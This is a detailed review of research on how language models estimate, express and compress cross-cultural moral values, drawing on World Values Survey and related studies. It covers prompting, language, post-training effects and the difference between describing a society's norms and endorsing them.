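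On the World Values Survey, the correlation between models' ratings and people's answers was 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma. Many older or smaller models had correlations close to zero. A few had negative correlations, which means they tended to rate acts as more acceptable where people rated them as less acceptable.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, got much better results from 20 models, some of which were also in the earlier study. They asked each model to recall the main social norms about an act in a country, reason about whether people there would accept it, and then give a rating. They averaged each model's ratings over five attempts. Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-4o and Gemini Pro reached 0.89. The lowest was 0.67, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

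These correlations pool all 1,045 pairs of act and country, so a model can score well just by rating bribery as worse than divorce, as people do nearly everywhere.

The scores also depend heavily on the method. GPT-4o gave direct ratings in both studies, but its correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The step-by-step prompt may have helped, but it can't explain the results for Llama 3.3, a large open model from Meta. When the researchers compared sentence probabilities, which involves no reasoning, Llama 3.3 scored 0.04 in the first study and 0.66 in the second, even though the survey was the same and the sentences were nearly identical. Neither paper explains the difference, so a correlation of 0.90 shows only what one research group obtained with one procedure.

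The ranking of models also changed with the survey. Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese-made model, scored 0.70 on the World Values Survey, 18th of 20 models, but 0.87 on the Pew questions, close to the best model's 0.89.

Averaged over all the models in *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. It was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, and Zewail and her co-authors found the largest errors in two of those regions. The two studies used different questions and respondents, so their agreement makes it more likely that models really do worse there.

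Still, the size of the gap is uncertain, because a high correlation is harder to achieve when people rate most acts alike. Swedes are far more accepting of homosexuality than of suicide, while very few Nigerians accept either. A model that knew both countries equally well would probably have a higher correlation in Sweden, where ratings of the acts are further apart. In the study of everyday norms, a similar problem explained much of the models' apparent advantage in richer countries, but Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri did not adjust for it.

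### Clear wrongs and disputed issues in the same test

Both studies asked the same models about clear wrongs and disputed issues in the same countries. The table shows the mean absolute error for ten acts. The ratings run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is a little under half a point on the survey's ten-point scale.

| Act | Earlier study, all models | *EvalMORAAL*, three best models |
|---|---|---|
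| Political violence | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| A man beating his wife | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Stealing property | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Accepting a bribe | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Cheating on taxes | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Homosexuality | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Abortion | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Casual sex | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Divorce | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Euthanasia | 0.38 | 0.25 |

In the earlier study, models made their largest errors on acts that most people condemn, the opposite of what the tests on clear cases would suggest. This is probably because many of the older models' ratings carried little information. A model that rated every act 0, the middle of the scale, would be off by 0.91 on wife-beating, which Americans rate 1.4 out of ten on average (−0.91 on this scale). It would be off by only 0.11 on an act that a country rates 5 out of ten. The model would therefore appear to judge divorce much better than wife-beating, even though its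 ratings contained no information about either.

In the best models in *EvalMORAAL*, this problem had largely disappeared. They were about as accurate on theft, bribery and tax fraud as on divorce and casual sex, and less accurate on homosexuality and abortion. But their largest errors were still on violence. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri suggest that cultures differ strongly on violence and that models need more cultural knowledge about it.

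That explanation doesn't fit well with another of their figures. All 20 models condemned wife-beating, with an average rating of −0.87, or about 1.6 out of ten. Their average error on it was about 0.49, or 2.2 points. No country can average below 1, so models that rate the act at 1.6 can miss by 2.2 points on average only if the countries average at least 2.6, which is far above the American figure. Either people in many countries are much more tolerant of wife-beating than Americans are, or something went wrong in the scoring. The researchers counted "don't know" and refusals as the middle of the scale, which would raise a country's average, but only by about 0.2 points if one person in twenty gave one of those responses. The large errors on violence are therefore weak evidence that models misunderstand it.

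Neither study shows how well models rank the countries on each act separately. No published study seems to have used the same models and populations to compare how well models' answers correlate with differences between societies on clear harms and on culturally variable acts. Countries may differ too little on clear harms for their ranking to mean much. If every country's average lies between 1.2 and 1.6, their order is mostly sampling error. The available evidence can show whether models are too lenient or too strict about wife-beating, but not whether they can identify the countries where people tolerate it most.

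### Models' own views, act by act

In the second task, the model gives its own opinion. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 13 acts from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in the languages the surveys used in each country. They didn't name a country or ask what people there think. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted each language by its share of the survey interviews.

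Their study comes closest to directly comparing ordinary wrongdoing with disputed personal conduct, because they sorted the acts into four groups and compared the model's ratings with people's in each group.

| Acts | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Civic offences: claiming benefits one isn't entitled to, avoiding fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Low, with some differences between countries | Close to 1 in nearly every language, and stricter than people in most countries |
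| Personal and bioethical issues: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much more accepting in Western countries | Close to Western levels in every language |
| Public order: suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Large differences within both Western and non-Western groups | More accepting than people in non-Western countries, mixed for Western ones |
| Political violence | Low nearly everywhere | Often in the middle of the scale, with large differences between languages |

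The model agreed with people about which civic offences are wrong but judged them more harshly. Some people think avoiding a bus fare is occasionally excusable, but the model made hardly any allowance for this in any language.

The model's ratings of personal and bioethical issues varied much less between languages than people's ratings varied between countries. These issues accounted for most of the convergence Vicario and his co-authors found between Western and non-Western countries.

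The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these errors. Vicario and colleagues write in one passage that the model was more restrictive than people in non-Western countries, and in another that its answers matched those of Western countries, where people are more accepting. The second account is much more likely, and it implies that the model was more permissive than people in non-Western countries. The paper is also unclear about public order. The results section describes a consistent shift towards acceptance outside the West, but the discussion reports no strong distortion along cultural lines.

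Political violence is the most surprising group because it is the only one in which people nearly everywhere agree but the model did not. It comes closer to a clear harm than any other act in the study, although some people may think of a justified uprising. Vicario and his co-authors suggest that the answer depends on how the model interprets the phrase, including the severity and context of the violence. The group has only one question, so a few translations that suggest protest instead of killing could account for much of the variation.

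The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that models agree with people on clear wrongs and diverge on variable ones. The results for civic offences fit this idea, but those for political violence do not. The study also leaves out theft, wife-beating, terrorism and violence against other people, because the researchers kept only the 13 acts that appear in both surveys. None of the civic offences has an obvious individual victim.

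Part of the sameness also comes from the method. Argentina, Chile and Mexico held all their interviews in Spanish, so the model's score for all three is identical. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia also share one score because they all used Arabic. In Nigeria, 55% of the interviews were in English, so over half of its score is the same answer the model gave for Britain. The test shows what users get, since a Lebanese and an Egyptian who ask in Arabic without mentioning their country would receive much the same answer, but it cannot show whether the model knows that Lebanon differs from Egypt.

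GPT-4o-mini is also old and small by current standards. Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* compared more models but fewer languages. It put 260 World Values Survey questions to versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped by language more than by model. So a model has no single default profile, and a test in English describes only how it answers in English.

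### The Economist's test of 25 models

In 2026, The Economist ran the broadest recent test of models' own views, putting World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models. It placed the models on the survey's map of cultures. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment.

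Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that every model except Talkie, which was trained only on text published before 1931, fell on the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Even Talkie was less traditional than countries in Latin America and Africa, and none of the 25 models reflected the values of those regions. On the other axis, Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that a DeepSeek model was the most secular of all.

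The Economist's article reports that models answering in English were often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. This is not very surprising, because the comparison is between single respondents and national averages. Plenty of individual Swedes are more secular or more tolerant than the average Swede, so they would also fall outside the range of national averages. It is more telling that so many models, from American, Chinese and European companies, fall on the same side. If models varied as much as individual people do, some would land near the averages for Nigeria or Guatemala.

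Tunguz's *AI Worldviews* found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost identical on the map, while DeepSeek R1 and a later DeepSeek model were far apart. A company's name or nationality is therefore a poor guide to its models' opinions. The models also disagreed on questions that are more about politics than personal morality. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes their answers on whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright. Asked whether schools should teach children about gender identity, Claude set out the arguments on each side and declined to choose. A survey that accepts only a number would have recorded an opinion that Claude doesn't volunteer in conversation.

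A finding that models lean towards one part of the world also depends on which countries are compared. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a study by Transformer Lab, a Toronto company, which found that leading models matched Canadian opinion more closely than American opinion on a range of social and political questions. "American" is therefore too crude a label for the models' default views, even for those built by American companies.

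### Advising a user

People who ask a model about their marriage usually want advice rather than a rating. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested the third task with ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question about what to do. In one, a family is pressing someone to marry a person they feel nothing for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. In another, a husband expects his new wife to give up her career.

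Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dilemmas for users from ten countries. The users wrote in English or in their country's main survey language, and some messages included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

Jeripity Venkata found that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values would predict. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than predicted, by 0.43 points, which he attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan.

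These figures are unusable. He based the benchmark's values for each country on five World Values Survey questions, and according to the survey's questionnaire, four of them are not about what he thought they were.

| Question | What the audit used it for | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
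| 71 | Deference to authority | How much confidence people have in the government |
| 75 | Women's careers | How much confidence people have in universities |

Only the question on the importance of religion measures what Jeripity Venkata intended, and he used it for just two of the ten dilemmas. On the two marriage dilemmas, for example, Japan received the top score of 5 because its people were less enthusiastic about greater respect for authority than those of the other nine countries. He read this score as acceptance of divorce. He found the same reversal when he left out the marriage and gender dilemmas, but most of the others also rely on the wrong questions.

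The scores also have a problem of scale. Jeripity Venkata writes that he converted each country's average using the lowest and highest possible answers to the question. But China scores 1 and Mexico 5 on confidence in the government, which would mean that every Chinese respondent had a great deal of confidence and every Mexican respondent had none at all. He must have used the lowest and highest country averages instead. So the difference between a country's score and a score for the advice has no clear meaning, even when the question is the right one.

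The advice scores are still useful because they do not depend on the survey. The judges treated 3 as balanced, and the English replies averaged 4.23 when no country was mentioned, which is clearly individualist. The table shows the average when the user wrote in English and named a country.

| Country named | Score for the advice |
|---|---|
| India | 3.05 |
| China | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 3.50 |
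| South Korea | 3.77 |
| Nigeria | 3.78 |
| Russia | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.40 |

Adding one sentence about where the user came from made the advice less individualist for every country except Germany. For India, it became almost exactly balanced. Writing in the local language without naming the country had less effect. Hindi lowered the average score to 3.15, but in the other languages it stayed between 3.90 and 4.10. A Korean who writes in Korean and doesn't mention Korea will therefore get advice close to what an American would get.

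The judges knew which country each user came from, and could have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. Nigerian users wrote in English, so when they didn't name their country, their messages were identical to the Americans', which allows a rough check. The judges scored the replies to these messages 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, which suggests that the label made little difference. But the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and both are language models that may share the advisers' idea of what counts as balanced.

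The dilemmas also favour individualist advice. Jeripity Venkata meant them to be neutral, but in most of them the user has already said what they want. The student who wants to leave a degree course hates it "deeply" and feels "suffocated every day". The new wife says she doesn't want to give up her career. The person whose relatives object to therapy has a doctor's recommendation and says they need help. Someone from a close-knit community might well support them too. It is hard to tell whether a model's advice reflects Western values or just sides with the user without matching dilemmas where the user leans the other way, such as a wife who wants to leave her job while her friends urge her to stay.

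The models' advice was not uniformly individualist. When a user was sure that a manager had made a harmful decision, all three tended to advise caution. Most people from any of the ten countries might say the same to someone whose job was at risk. The audit included no human advice for comparison, so it can't show whether a relative or colleague in Nigeria or Germany, for example, would have answered differently.

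## Why do models make cultures look alike?

Models understate how much societies differ, by more than half in the 90-society survey of everyday norms. There are four main explanations. A model may lack information about these differences. It may have the information but not use it when someone asks in the usual way. It may have learned which societies are stricter but not by how much. Or its training as a chatbot may have pushed its answers about every society towards one set of values.

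The last explanation depends on how companies build chatbots. They first train a model, called a base model, to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, until it responds helpfully and avoids giving offence.

### What models read about other societies

Writers rarely mention an ordinary norm unless someone breaks it or it surprises a foreigner, so a model has to infer most norms from stories and conversations.

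Those stories also come mostly from a few societies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes an analysis of more than 1,800 training datasets, most of which came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2%.

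A model trained on this text has read about many American bus rides and very few Rwandan ones. When someone asks it about Rwanda, its best guess is close to the world average, with a small adjustment for what it has read about the region. Guessing this way would make societies look alike, but it would be sensible for a model with little information. If the model's guesses are the best possible given what it knows, their spread equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the guesses and the truth. With a correlation of 0.3, the compression ratio should therefore be 0.3.

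A model may also have learned the information but fail to use it. It may have learned Turkish manners from Turkish novels, but answer a question in English using what English speakers have written about Turkey. Ramezani and Xu raised a related problem in 2023. When a model misjudges a country's norms, it is unclear whether its training text left them out or described them from an outsider's point of view.

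Text can also show which way cultures differ without showing by how much. A travel guide that warns against kissing in public won't give the country's average rating of how acceptable it is.

Post-training could also make a model's estimates for different cultures more alike. If the people who write and rank example answers favor firm disapproval of hitting a wife, a model may learn to give that answer even when asked what people in another country think. The effect would probably be strongest for societies that appear little in the training data, because the model has less information to counter the approved answer.

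| Explanation | Order of societies | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Mostly wrong | Adding information about the society |
| Information the prompt doesn't reach | Wrong with some prompts, better with others | A different prompt or language |
| Direction known, size unknown | Mostly right | Stretching the estimates |
| Post-training | Worse than in the base model | Different post-training |

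### Would stretching the estimates help?

The published figures suggest that roughly doubling the differences models estimate between societies would make the estimates worse. Doubling would have fixed most of the problem if models had ranked societies correctly and only understated the gaps. Dividing a model's cross-society correlation by its compression ratio gives roughly the real difference to expect for each point of difference the model estimates. The result should be above 1 if the model only understates the differences. It is about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.55 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So when Claude's estimates for two societies differ by one point, the survey results differ by only about half a point on average.

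Random variation in the models' answers accounts for part of this. Removing that variation raises the figures to between about 0.5 and 0.95, still below 1. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over 150 scenarios, but it shows that the models' estimates vary too much for how accurate they are. Similarly, a weather forecaster who picks temperatures at random from a narrow band understates how much the weather varies, but widening the band wouldn't improve the forecasts.

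The models don't seem to have trouble with the rating scale either. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling repeated 30 scenarios with a scale from 0 to 100. The compression ratios were 0.41 to 0.47, almost the same as the 0.39 to 0.46 on the original scale. Misjudging how much societies differ could still be part of the explanation for kissing and flirting, where GPT-5 ranked the societies fairly well.

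### Asking in the local language

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested whether English prompts were hiding information by repeating the same number of scenarios for 16 societies, using translations from the original survey. The table's last column gives the share of the shortfall in spread (the gap between the compression ratio and 1) that disappeared with the translated prompts.

| Model | Cross-society correlation, English → local | Compression ratio, English → local | Shortfall removed |
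|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.82 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 22% |

Every correlation rose, so the models have some information that English prompts don't elicit. But the improvement in spread is misleading. Claude's spread doubled while its ordering of the societies barely improved, so much of the new variation did not match real differences.

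A second test shows where that variation may come from. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, to separate the effect of language from that of country. When they asked about each country in its own language instead of English, Claude's compression ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but the share of the real differences it reproduced hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. GPT-5.4 and Gemini reproduced slightly more of the real differences than in English and GPT-5 slightly less, but all these changes were within the margin of error.

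The language of a prompt can change how a model uses the rating scale, which adds variation between countries without adding knowledge about them. Suppose a model rates everything half a point lower in Turkish than in German. Turkey will then look stricter than Germany even if the model has learned nothing about either country.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. For each point of difference in the survey, the models' estimates differed by −0.02 to 0.10 points in English and −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, where a negative number means the wrong direction. The survey had only 55 Algerian respondents, so some of the measured difference is noise, which would lower these figures even for a good model. Still, an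 Arabic prompt should have helped if the models had learned the difference from Arabic text.

Rewording the question helped slightly. The compression ratios rose to between 0.46 and 0.55 when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, without asking the model to imagine survey respondents.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories in different languages. Nearly all the models drew morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. Prompts tailored to each language made Gemini 2.5's morals more varied and GPT-4o's less varied. Two small models' morals varied more than people's, but they also matched people's morals poorly, so the variation was probably error.

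*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that models' ratings of moral stories differed more across nine languages when the stories only hinted at the institutions involved than when they described them explicitly. This suggests that models fill in missing details differently in different languages, though not that they fill them in as local people would.

### Naming a country or a culture

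Telling the model whose view to take can also draw out information. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten World Values Survey questions to five OpenAI models. With no country named, all five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then asked the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4 and the later models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. The one-line instruction therefore recovered some information that the plain question had missed, but it brought no improvement for the remaining 19% to 29% of countries.

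Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer as, say, a Turkish person. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but naming the culture brought them closer to those of people from that culture. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers remained closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

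The table shows how much average answers varied across 11 countries, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The figures for models are averages over all ten.

| Question | People | Local language only | Local language and culture | English and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Casual sex | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
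| Suicide | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Importance of knowing about science | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average of 39 World Values Survey questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Across all the questions, the models' answers varied nearly as much as people's, but they varied far less on homosexuality and abortion, as we would expect if post-training had taught the models a single view of those subjects. Two features of the study weaken this evidence. The researchers chose the ten moral questions because people's answers to them vary most, so any model with patchy knowledge would fall furthest short there. The measure of variation also divides the spread of a model's ratings by their mean, so a model that rates homosexuality as highly justifiable everywhere gets a lower figure than a strict model with the same spread.

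On the science question, the models had the opposite problem. When only the language changed, their answers varied almost twice as much as people's. Some variation between languages also comes from how the questions are worded. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that where the survey's English version asks about "having casual sex", the German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage.

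### Why the default looks American

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling also asked their four models to rate the 150 everyday scenarios without naming a society. Three models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a very close second.

This default profile matches the models' picture of America better than it matches Americans' own ratings. When the researchers compared it with the survey ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. So a model's unprompted answers about manners are not a reliable guide even to American manners.

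There is only weak evidence that models start from American judgments and adjust too little for other societies. Each model's default, its estimate when no country is named, was 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of its estimates for the 90 named societies. Its estimate for a typical single society was about as far from that average. The models do change their estimates when a country is named, but often in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

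If post-training by American companies caused the American default, Chinese models should have a different one. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. Each answered the moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey's 19 moral questions. The researchers compared the pattern of high and low ratings with the answers of thousands of Chinese and American people, using a similarity score from −1 to 1.

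All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.3 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in either country's language, or telling a model that it was a national of that country, raised its similarity to people from there by about 0.04 on average. Compared with Chinese respondents, the models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex and less accepting of parents beating children.

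On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap came mainly from care, which models and Americans rated highly and Chinese respondents rated about average. The questionnaire is a weaker test, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But the models leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did.

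Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause because companies keep their training data secret. They suggest that the models share English text, that some Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American models, and that post-training for "harmlessness" teaches a model to value care. All three could be true. Chinese and American models can lean the same way and still differ. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives.

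### What post-training changes

The most direct way to test the effect of post-training is to compare the same model before and after it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Tulu 3 models, which other developers built from Llama 3.1 and released after each stage of post-training. Ziaei gave the models descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and asked them to predict each person's answers to six questions. Each description was about 60 words long and covered age, sex, religion and general outlook.

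The table shows the spread of predicted answers within a country divided by the spread of the real answers. The compression ratio, by contrast, compares countries' averages. For the last row, Ziaei took the model that had learned from people's preferences and trained it further on the survey.

| Version | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
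| After training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |
| After training on the survey | 0.76 | 0.33 | 57.9% |

The first stage of post-training halved the overall spread, and the spread shrank much more outside the WEIRD countries than in them. Ziaei found a similar gap in most of the other models she tested, but hardly any in Qwen 3.5, a small Chinese model.

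The base model's wide spread of answers does not prove greater knowledge, since random answers would also be spread widely. Its answers varied more than people's and were further from the truth on average. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, better than the model did at any stage before survey training. Post-training may have removed mostly noise, but that doesn't as easily explain why the spread shrank so unevenly between countries.

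The wife-beating results come closest to showing a learned verdict. GPT-4o and the survey-trained Tulu model predicted "never justifiable" for every respondent in all 11 countries where the question was asked. But the average answer was 3.44 out of 10 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria, all well above the American average. These figures help explain the models' large errors on wife-beating in *EvalMORAAL*.

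Ziaei concludes that the models have learned the socially desirable answer, but there is a simpler possible explanation. "Never justifiable" is the most common answer overall, so a model asked for one person's most likely answer could choose it every time, even if it has learned that Kenyans' answers vary more. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for the distribution of answers and then sampled from it, the variation came back, so GPT-4o had at least some information that its single answers did not show.

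Its exact matches fell by 12 percentage points, but some drop is unavoidable. If 70% of people give one answer and 30% another, a model that always gives the common answer matches 70% of the time, while a model that gives both answers in the correct proportions matches only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Rewarding a model for exact matches therefore rewards it for making people look alike.

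### Training on survey answers

Training a model on moral surveys can improve its estimates of different countries' views while making it worse at judgments it already handled well. In 2023, Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2, a small model with no post-training, on individual World Values Survey answers. On pairs of act and country that the model had not seen, its pooled correlation with country averages rose from 0.27 to 0.83. But its correlation with English speakers' ratings of mostly uncontroversial acts fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

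Some of that gain may have little to do with culture. The correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.76 for unfamiliar countries, but a model can raise a pooled correlation by learning each act's usual rating. For unfamiliar acts, the correlation reached only 0.51. Post-training also can't fully explain why models make cultures look alike, because GPT-2's estimates for other countries were poor without it.

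Later studies found that training models on survey answers makes their responses more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then asked them to answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. Every model matched real answers better after training, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But a measure of how much answers differed between people from different countries fell from 17.5–31.2 to below 11, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. When asked about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much", a middle answer that is never far wrong, while 54% of people chose "trust somewhat".

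Zhang and colleagues also recorded which of the models' internal units (neurons) responded most strongly to each question before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards, and the newly active set was less than half the size of the original. They suggest that training squeezed the information about different cultures into a smaller part of the model. They don't claim to have proved this, and less active neurons may still carry information. The models may also have had too little to learn from, since the answers came from only 280 people.

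Ramezani and Xu's results may look so different from Zhang and colleagues' because the two studies measured the models' answers differently. Ramezani and Xu compared probabilities, which let them detect even a small shift between countries, while Zhang and colleagues took single answers, which hide such shifts until the most likely answer changes.

Ziaei tried several ways to restore the lost spread. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely answers more often, changed only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tulu model's predictions. She also trained Qwen by rewarding each answer according to how many people in the relevant country had given it. This reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, and the spread fell from 0.70 to 0.21.

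Replacing about 5% of Tulu's answers with those of untrained Qwen raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. But Qwen was right only 39% of the time, so some of the extra spread was error. A remedy has to add variation where people's judgments vary, and none of these training methods has been shown to do that.

### How to separate the explanations

Missing information best explains why models make cultures look alike on everyday manners. The models rank societies poorly, Arabic prompts did not help them tell Algeria from Saudi Arabia, and they do best on behaviour that people write about openly. Better prompts recover some information but leave most of the error. Post-training is a more likely cause where there is an approved answer, as with wife-beating and perhaps homosexuality, but researchers have not yet shown how much it contributes to making countries look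 alike.

An experiment with the Llama and Tulu models could separate these causes. Researchers would ask the base model and each later version to estimate the average ratings of the 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies, then do the same for the 19 World Values Survey acts. They would give every version the same worked examples, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and calculate each estimate from the probabilities of all possible answers. If the base model ranked the societies more accurately than the later versions, post-training would be the cause. If its estimates only varied more between societies, without a more accurate ranking, the extra variation would be noise.

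The researchers could then train a simple statistical model to predict the survey ratings from the language model's internal activity, and test it on societies and behaviours left out of its training. If its predictions were more accurate than the language model's own answers, the language model would contain the information but the prompt would not be drawing it out. If they were no more accurate, the researchers could add short descriptions of local manners, written by people who live there, to the prompt. A large improvement would then suggest that the information had been missing.

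Llama 3.1 is old by current standards, but it can't have memorised the answers to the 90-society survey because Meta released it in 2024, before the results came out.

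## Which moral judgments should a model match?

Even if a model could estimate every country's moral opinions perfectly, its developers would still have to decide whether it should report those opinions, adopt them, or give its own judgment. Anyone who builds a test of moral agreement must similarly decide whose judgments count as correct. That is a moral choice, and researchers have not agreed on it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of research on fitting AI systems to human values, finds that some studies ask whether a model matches a particular population, while others treat values as a property of the model itself.

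### Describing a norm and endorsing it

Afrobarometer, an African survey network, asked people in 39 countries whether a man can be justified in using "physical discipline" on his wife if she has done something he dislikes or thinks is wrong. M’Cormack-Hale, Patel and Diouf (2023), in *Combating gender-based violence tops Africa's agenda for women’s rights*, analysed 54,436 interviews from 2021 to 2023. On average across the countries, 31% said it was "sometimes" or "always" justified and 69% said "never", but answers varied widely between countries.

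| Country | Sometimes or always justified | Never justified |
|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | 3% | 97% |
| Kenya | 19% | 81% |
| Nigeria | 21% | 79% |
| Niger | 52% | 46% |
| Guinea | 67% | 33% |

If someone asks what Guineans think about a man hitting his wife, the accurate answer is that about two thirds accept it in at least some circumstances. If someone asks whether a man may hit his wife, a model that gave the first answer can say no without contradicting itself. A survey can test only the first answer, because it measures what people accept, not whether they are right to accept it.

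Where most people accept wife-beating, a model has good reason not to match their judgment. The violence hurts the wife whatever her neighbours think, and the husband's only excuse is that she displeased him. But a woman who asks a model for help is better off if its answer takes account of the local custom as well as condemning the violence. She needs to know how her community and the police are likely to respond before deciding where to turn. Across the 39 countries, 52% of people thought it likely that others in the community would criticise, harass or shame a woman who reported violence to the police, and 81% thought it likely that the police would take her case seriously.

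UNICEF's *Attitudes and social norms on violence* warns that people who give supportive answers about wife-beating do not necessarily approve of it, and that their answers should be read as a sign of how far their society accepts it. The answers also depend on the survey. In the World Values Survey data that Ziaei used, Kenyans were clearly more tolerant of wife-beating than Nigerians, but in Afrobarometer's survey the two were almost level. The surveys used different wording, scales and samples, so even a model meant only to describe what Kenyans think has no single answer to match.

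The opposite mistake is to give a moral verdict instead of describing what people believe. GPT-4o may have done this when it predicted that even Kenyans would all call wife-beating "never justifiable". Post-training may encourage this mistake. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, including bargaining and negotiation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Explicitly asking for a prediction of what a person would do did not close the gap.

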